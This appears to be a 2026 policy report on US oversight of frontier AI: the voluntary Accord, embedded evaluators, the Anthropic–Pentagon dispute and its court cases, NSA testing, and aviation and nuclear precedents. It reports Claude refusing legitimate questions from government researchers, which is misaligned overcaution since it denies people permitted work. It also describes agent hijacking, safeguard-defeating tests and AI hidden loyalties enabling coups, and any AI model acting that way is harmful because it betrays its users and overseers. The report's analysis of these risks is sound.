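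Clayton has publicly gone further than the Accord. In a television interview on 17 October, he said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reports. He said the Force was considering making companies report incidents, citing the visa applications as a reason. Officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a recurrence. Clayton also rejected the idea that a company could escape responsibility because its agent had acted on its own.

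The Accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government, so mandatory reporting would be its most important addition. Someone would still have to decide which incidents count, how quickly companies must report them (the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours) and to whom. The Force can only recommend such a requirement. To impose one, the president would need a new statute or an existing one that was broad enough, as Biden claimed the Defense Production Act was in 2023.

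### The December milestones

The Force met the six signatories on 3 December, and the White House then published the first dates for carrying out the Accord. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, both quote the statement. The companies agreed to:

- form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026;
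- announce by the same day a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

Each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. The White House used firmer wording for the other dates, even though the committee is the only layer of oversight with authority over management.

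The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The auditor could help write those standards, but it would later be judging its own work, which California's AB 1405 forbids for audits under state law. Neither news report says whether all six companies will use the same minimum standards or mentions a penalty for missing a deadline.

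The Force's report is due about a day after the last milestone. Unless the companies move faster than they promised, the Force will have to recommend policy before auditors have had much time to test the controls.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had already promised closer scrutiny than the Accord requires. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development and committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

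Publication soon became an issue in the negotiations. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, sources told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which might discourage other staff from speaking freely to the evaluators.

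Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic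 removed.

This is a substantial improvement on METR's earlier work from outside. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. The evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outside reviewer sees what the company hands over, while an evaluator with access like an employee's can also look for problems that the company didn't think to mention or would prefer not to disclose.

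Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

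Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange than their access, because the companies choose them. Anthropic says evaluators should own no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that METR takes no funding from AI companies. However, METR used free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

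Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, looks less independent. Anthropic has named it as another evaluator, but Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together, Tom's Hardware reports. Faculty could therefore judge products that its parent company had helped to pay for, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's requirement of financial independence.

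The small number of evaluators is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag for *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. Krell still preferred six evaluators to none. The number matters less if the evaluators can choose what to examine.

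OpenAI had not presented a plan of its own by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware. The Accord does not require it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated "similar steps across the industry", but a company could satisfy the Accord's third layer with an auditor who visited once and never saw a training run. Amodei now wants a law that requires embedded evaluators.

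### Is self-policing enough?

Speed is the best argument for self-policing. The last of the December milestones falls about four months after the companies signed, whereas audits under the Illinois law begin in 2028 and Congress has passed nothing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that passing laws "can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". The companies also know their own systems, and their engineers can add a control one week and change it the next if it fails, without waiting for an agency to amend a rule.

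Clayton also wants a dialogue between companies and government that is "candid and comprehensive" and keeps officials informed without holding developers back. A company that expects a fine may consult its lawyers before it reports a fault. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed testing incidents this year without a legal duty to do so. But outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents the companies kept to themselves, and Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting suggests that he does not want to depend on their goodwill.

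A signatory to the Accord does not break the law merely by failing to hire an auditor, and companies that did not sign have not promised to hire one. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same flaw, though the Accord is more specific about who should check whom. Compliance would be easier to verify if companies had to publish their auditors' names and findings.

Auditors also have reason to want rules. A professional auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The invented regulator Alder faced the same problem of undercutting, and the Accord does not solve it.

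Self-policing could also work by example. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company attracts staff and customers and pushes competitors to copy it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the standard Anthropic sets is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, competitors could match Anthropic's practices and still be unsafe.

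Speed and expertise are good reasons to let companies design the controls, but weaker reasons to let them abandon those controls without a penalty. Candour is a stronger argument against penalties, because fear of punishment can discourage reporting. However, a law could protect companies that report problems promptly and punish those that conceal them.

### How the promises could become binding

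The Accord is probably not a contract enforceable in court, because it records no clear exchange between the government and the companies, and Trump described the obligation as moral. A company that lied about what it had done could still face penalties under other laws.

Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to them. If a signatory falsely told investors that an independent auditor had tested its controls, the SEC or investors who lost money could sue, although they would generally have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The ban also covers sales of shares in private companies. A dated promise to hire an auditor is easier to test in court than a promise of "robust" controls, which a judge might dismiss as vague optimism.

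The board committee creates a separate risk for directors under company law. Shareholders can sue them for knowingly ignoring signs of serious wrongdoing, though such cases are hard to win. An auditor's written warning would make it harder for directors to claim they knew nothing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that an advisory committee has recommended that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. The recommendation is not binding unless the SEC adopts it as a rule.

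The FTC and state attorneys general could use consumer protection law against companies that make false claims to customers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order that requires the company to keep its promises, then seek fines if the company violates the order. Such orders often last 20 years. However, Ferguson both chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force that works with the signatories, a conflict that state attorneys general do not have.

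Contracts are the most direct way to enforce these commitments. A federal agency or a large bank could refuse to buy a model unless its developer maintained all four layers and handed over the audit report. A developer that broke those terms could lose the contract or owe damages. One that knowingly lied about complying to obtain federal money could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. The contract terms made public so far mostly restrict the evaluators. One contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

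The promise to meet and set common standards carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. A signatory's lawyers may therefore advise it to keep the shared standards modest.

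## Ties between security agencies and AI companies

A federal agency that buys AI models can use its contracts to impose safety conditions on the developer. It can also insist that the developer drop its own conditions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Security agencies also test frontier models and help guard them against theft, and the government has begun to buy shares in companies it considers strategic.

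### The government as customer

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Even the full amount is small for OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn billions of dollars a year from other customers. Access to classified work is worth more to them. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and defence contractors build its Claude models into products they sell to the government. A developer that falls out with the Pentagon can lose those indirect sales too. The agencies get models they could not easily build themselves, and the developer can threaten to withhold the next one or restrict its use.

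National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, reduces AI developers' leverage over the government. It orders agencies to adopt advanced models quickly from several vendors so that no one company is indispensable, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes these as companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

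The memorandum also requires vendors to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a system that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This protects commanders from a supplier switching off a model during an operation, but it could also delay an urgent repair if officials were slow to approve it.

National security agencies still may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech, according to the CADE Project's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". The limits bind only the government, and they give a vendor no right to withdraw its model if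 it thinks an agency has broken them.

### The government as tester

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public or include every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by early May 2026, but Meta had not.

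The UK has a counterpart, the AI Security Institute, in its civilian science and technology ministry. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the British institute access for such testing. Cooperation then improved, and in late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They measured how well the models could help with biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tried to defeat the Anthropic model's safeguards.

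None of these agreements lets the testers block a release. The British institute calls itself a secondary check and leaves the release decision to the developer. An American tester who found a serious danger could warn the company or alert officials with other powers, such as export controls. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 while CAISI tested it because the White House had asked it to, though its testing agreement did not require the delay.

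Companies get expert testing and can tell customers about it. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to want the flaws found, and said it fixed them within one business day. The agreements would be harder to sustain if testers found a danger that took six months to fix, because the company could release the model anyway and refuse access to the next one.

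### The government as protector and possible shareholder

Memorandum 11 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The NSA does this through its AI Security Center. The Congressional Research Service says the help could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support. The memorandum also covers distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another model's answers, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

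The NSA can intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications and warn an AI company that its network is a target. A company cannot gather that intelligence itself, even if it hires good security engineers. By cooperating, the agency also learns a good deal about how each company builds and defends its systems. A developer that depends on the agency's warnings has a reason to avoid quarrels with the government, even if nobody ever threatens to withhold the warnings.

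The US government could gain another kind of influence over a developer by owning part of it. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the same month that Pentagon leaders were thinking about stakes in defence contractors. A stake in a frontier developer would give the company a powerful ally and the public a share of the profits, but the state could then lose money by making safety decisions. If the government owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a six-month delay for safety tests cut the share price by 5%, the Treasury would lose $5 billion on paper and the officials who ordered the delay would have to explain the loss.

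### Movement of staff

People move between government and AI companies in both directions. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA and US Cyber Command until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later went to Anthropic. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the UK's AI Safety Institute, where she became chief technology officer. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers to advise it part-time. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer.

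Each move has an ordinary explanation. Few people are better qualified than Nakasone to advise a company worried about Chinese spies, and a government institute that refused to hire from industry would have few people able to test a frontier model. But officials may then judge companies they used to work for or hope to join. A job change alone does not prove that an official's judgement shifted. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the official's decisions about a future employer with decisions about its rivals.

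### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

By January 2026, Anthropic was letting the Pentagon use Claude for purposes including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked the model.

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on Claude's use but kept two that the Pentagon also wanted removed. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

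Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction. He said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still do great harm.

The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not be able to overrule the government on lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to telephone for permission if it needed an exception, a call nobody would want to make with a missile in the air. After the department lost in court in California, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a related argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer,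 2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what their tools will do.

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who decides when a use is legal but unwise. The department's own lawyers usually interpret "all lawful uses", often in secret, so the limit is less firm than it sounds.

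### From ultimatum to blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

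Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business that had nothing to do with defence.

The dispute quickly affected agencies that were not involved in it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. In 2025 the agency had helped the company build a filter to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's disagreement with the government as a customer had disrupted their cooperation on safety.

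Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two procurement laws. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum, where he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next morning he told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's contract

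OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. It said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Those limits sound like Anthropic's two restrictions, but the wording OpenAI published tied them largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which left the company less room to forbid something the law allowed. OpenAI also said the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared employees involved. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clearer ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

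Amodei, whose company had just lost the work to OpenAI, called the safeguards in OpenAI's contract "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If the contract's restriction on autonomous weapons follows whatever Pentagon policy is in force, the Pentagon can loosen it by rewriting that policy, which Memorandum 11 gave it 90 days to update. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. Outsiders cannot check how well that protection would work, because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract.

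In May the Pentagon announced further agreements to use AI on its classified networks. The companies included Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, but not Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law has its own route of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks. She wrote that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

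Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The court found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misused Section 3252, a 2010 law on sabotage by an "adversary". Before the ruling, the government had backed away from its central argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

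In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

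The second designation rests on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that a supplier need not intend harm. It was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude might limit what the military could do. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused questions from researchers at a government agency. According to the California record, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

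Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read this law as giving the government no grounds to blacklist a company for openly enforcing its own restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts applied different statutes, which explains why they could reach different results about what counts as a risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. On largely the same evidence, Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to the refusal of a contract term.

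The majority's reading of the law has implications well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

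### The position in December 2026

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law. That exclusion is narrower than what Hegseth announced in February. According to Mondaq, a contractor must stop using Claude for work on a defence contract once a contracting officer directs it to in writing, but may be able to keep using Claude in unrelated parts of its business.

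On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

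On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ban is much wider than the two restrictions in the California record. Michael also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which is working with Anthropic and the other signatories to carry out the Accord, so he helps supervise the safety promises of a company he calls a security risk.

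Each side had some power over the other in the dispute. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and found other suppliers willing to accept its terms, but it could not immediately do without Claude. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had failed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. The NSA uses Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model, for which Memorandum 11 allows a waiver, according to Breaking Defense.

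Anthropic kept its two restrictions and says the resulting exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. Anthropic's refusal covers only Claude, so the Pentagon can pursue the same uses with another company's model.

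Just Security noted at the time that some people suspected the dispute was also a reason for the export controls the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's models in June. No published evidence shows this, but a company in an open dispute with one department will naturally wonder about the motives of another, especially when the second department's order gives few reasons.

### When the tester wants the capability

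The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it has a use for a model that is good at hacking. Its director also decides which models count as covered frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency has this role instead of a civilian body. Developers can decline to hand over a model for review, but they "can't decline the label", as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

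The agency's interests could distort its judgement in opposite directions. It might exaggerate the danger of a public release, because a hacking tool is more useful to spies when nobody else has it and the flaws it finds remain unfixed. Or it might play down a danger because it wants the developer to stay in business and keep supplying better models. Outsiders could not easily detect either error, because the test is classified.

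For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, known as EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many users had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The NSA may have had good intelligence reasons for keeping the flaw secret, but the people put at risk had no say in the decision.

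Defenders of the arrangement reply that only these agencies know enough to run the tests. Testing whether a chatbot's advice would improve a nuclear weapon requires secret knowledge of how the weapon works. Judging whether a model could break into a well-defended network requires knowledge of the best attacks in use, and the NSA has collected and carried out such attacks. A civilian tester without that knowledge might pass a dangerous model or raise the alarm over information already in textbooks.

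This is a convincing argument for involving the agencies in testing, but not for letting one of them make the decision. In the 2025 work on nuclear questions, by contrast, government specialists supplied the secret expertise, Anthropic ran the filter, and neither needed the filter for a military operation. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute began chairing a taskforce that drew on experts from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies, so a civilian body can use classified knowledge. If it made the decision, it would need staff with security clearances and would still depend on the NSA to describe the threats honestly, but the NSA would have to persuade a decision-maker that gained nothing from keeping a hacking tool secret.

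### Should there be one national project?

A state that buys, tests and protects frontier models could go further and merge the leading companies' work into a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

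In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought lean against a single project but stress their uncertainty. They judge the idea mainly by its effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging American AI companies into a national project would end the race between them, so the project could stop to fix a dangerous fault without losing customers to a rival. But it might worsen the race with China, which could see the project as a bid for military dominance and speed up its own work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that rivals might even sabotage such a project before it succeeded. How much a merger slowed development would therefore depend on the size of the American lead and whether China believed American assurances.

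A single project would have fewer buildings, employees and networks to defend, and the state could give it military-grade protection. It would also be a more valuable target, since one successful theft could take everything. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the government can help several companies improve their security without merging them. Memorandum 11 now proposes this kind of help.

Their main worry is that a single project would give the officials running it too much power. Competing developers limit one another because customers and staff can leave a company that charges too much, hides a fault or puts its model to sinister uses, and its rivals have experts who can spot its false claims. Officials running a single project would face no such competition, and secrecy would make it harder for Congress and the public to know what they were doing.

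*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI could help someone seize power illegally. Today that requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. A leader might openly build systems that obey only him, or an insider might build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable models for planning, hacking and weapons design. A single national project would make such sole access more likely, because no developer outside it would be equally capable.

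Supporters of a national project can answer that private companies pose the same danger, since a developer with a long lead over its competitors could misuse that lead. They can add that nobody elected the companies' chief executives, while a public project would at least come under constitutional controls. That argument depends on how well the controls work in secret programmes. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies that apply to both cases, including independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI models, rules against systems that would help with a coup, and giving several institutions access to powerful models so that no small group has exclusive access.

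Memorandum 11 is mixed when judged by those remedies. Buying from several vendors makes it harder for any one company to plant loyal systems throughout the armed forces, and the ban on unapproved changes stops a vendor from quietly altering a model after delivery. But the same ban prevents a company from withdrawing a model that officials are using illegally, and companies that persistently restrict government use lose their contracts. Without those checks, soldiers, officials, courts and Congress would have to provide the main protection against abuse by the government.

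## The record of delegated oversight in other industries

Most arguments for and against private checks on AI developers are predictions. Decades of evidence are available from four older American arrangements, which involve aircraft makers, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and the telephone company AT&T.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can use it in the United States. The law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's engineers, known as designees. They examine designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Around 2020 the FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff and relied on about 7,500 designees across the industry. Many designees know the newest technology better than officials do.

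In 2005 the FAA began authorising units within companies to manage certification work. It intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, it delegated more and more as the project went on. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the change. Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and for 79 of 91, or 87%, by November 2016. The FAA approved the aircraft four months later. The agency's Boeing office had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 designees.

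The FAA did not learn enough about one new piece of software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and this was a more serious problem than the high share of certification work that manufacturers approved themselves. That share alone does not explain what went wrong. Four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, yet US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

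The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some unusual manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

Several decisions by Boeing kept the MCAS software from getting a proper FAA review. Boeing applied to amend the certificate of an existing 737, so the review focused on the changes and the parts they affected. It then presented MCAS as an addition to an established system. House investigators quoted by Good Morning America concluded that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical because it wanted to avoid "greater FAA scrutiny" and more pilot training.

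Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Many of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know how much the design had changed. By 2016 the work delegated to Boeing included the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

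Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several designees knew about this but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of designees reported "undue pressure".

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and that aircraft crashed too. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

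House staff blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they attributed to regulatory capture. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight-control software, until after the first crash. They also found that the Boeing employees designated to act for the FAA were not independent enough.

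The FAA had known about problems at Boeing for years. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 of the agency's enforcement cases and investigations, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. In 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the additional penalty because Boeing had missed its improvement targets.

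Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Act gives the FAA a say in who serves as a designee at large manufacturers and allows heavier penalties for pressuring designees. Before delegating work on critical systems, the agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

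The reforms did not solve Boeing's manufacturing problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Later that year, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024) concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing production problems were ineffective.

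The FAA began a more promising experiment with Boeing in September 2025. It had stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. Now it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA staff. Over eight months, inspectors saw similar production quality whoever issued the certificates, so the agency returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA therefore had comparative evidence before it restored the authority, although Boeing knew it was being tested and the comparison covered finished aircraft rather than new designs.

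A frontier developer can make its product more powerful after an early safety assessment, as Boeing did with MCAS. An auditor who sees only the first assessment would miss the change. Delegation is also harder for AI because officials have less routine work that they can safely hand over. Aviation has decades of settled standards for routine parts such as seats, while few features of frontier AI are as well understood.

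### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set operating standards and inspect their plants, and they fund it through dues. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

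INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes specialists on loan from other utilities, who may spend two weeks watching operators work and interviewing staff. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5. Ho Nieh, who chairs the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

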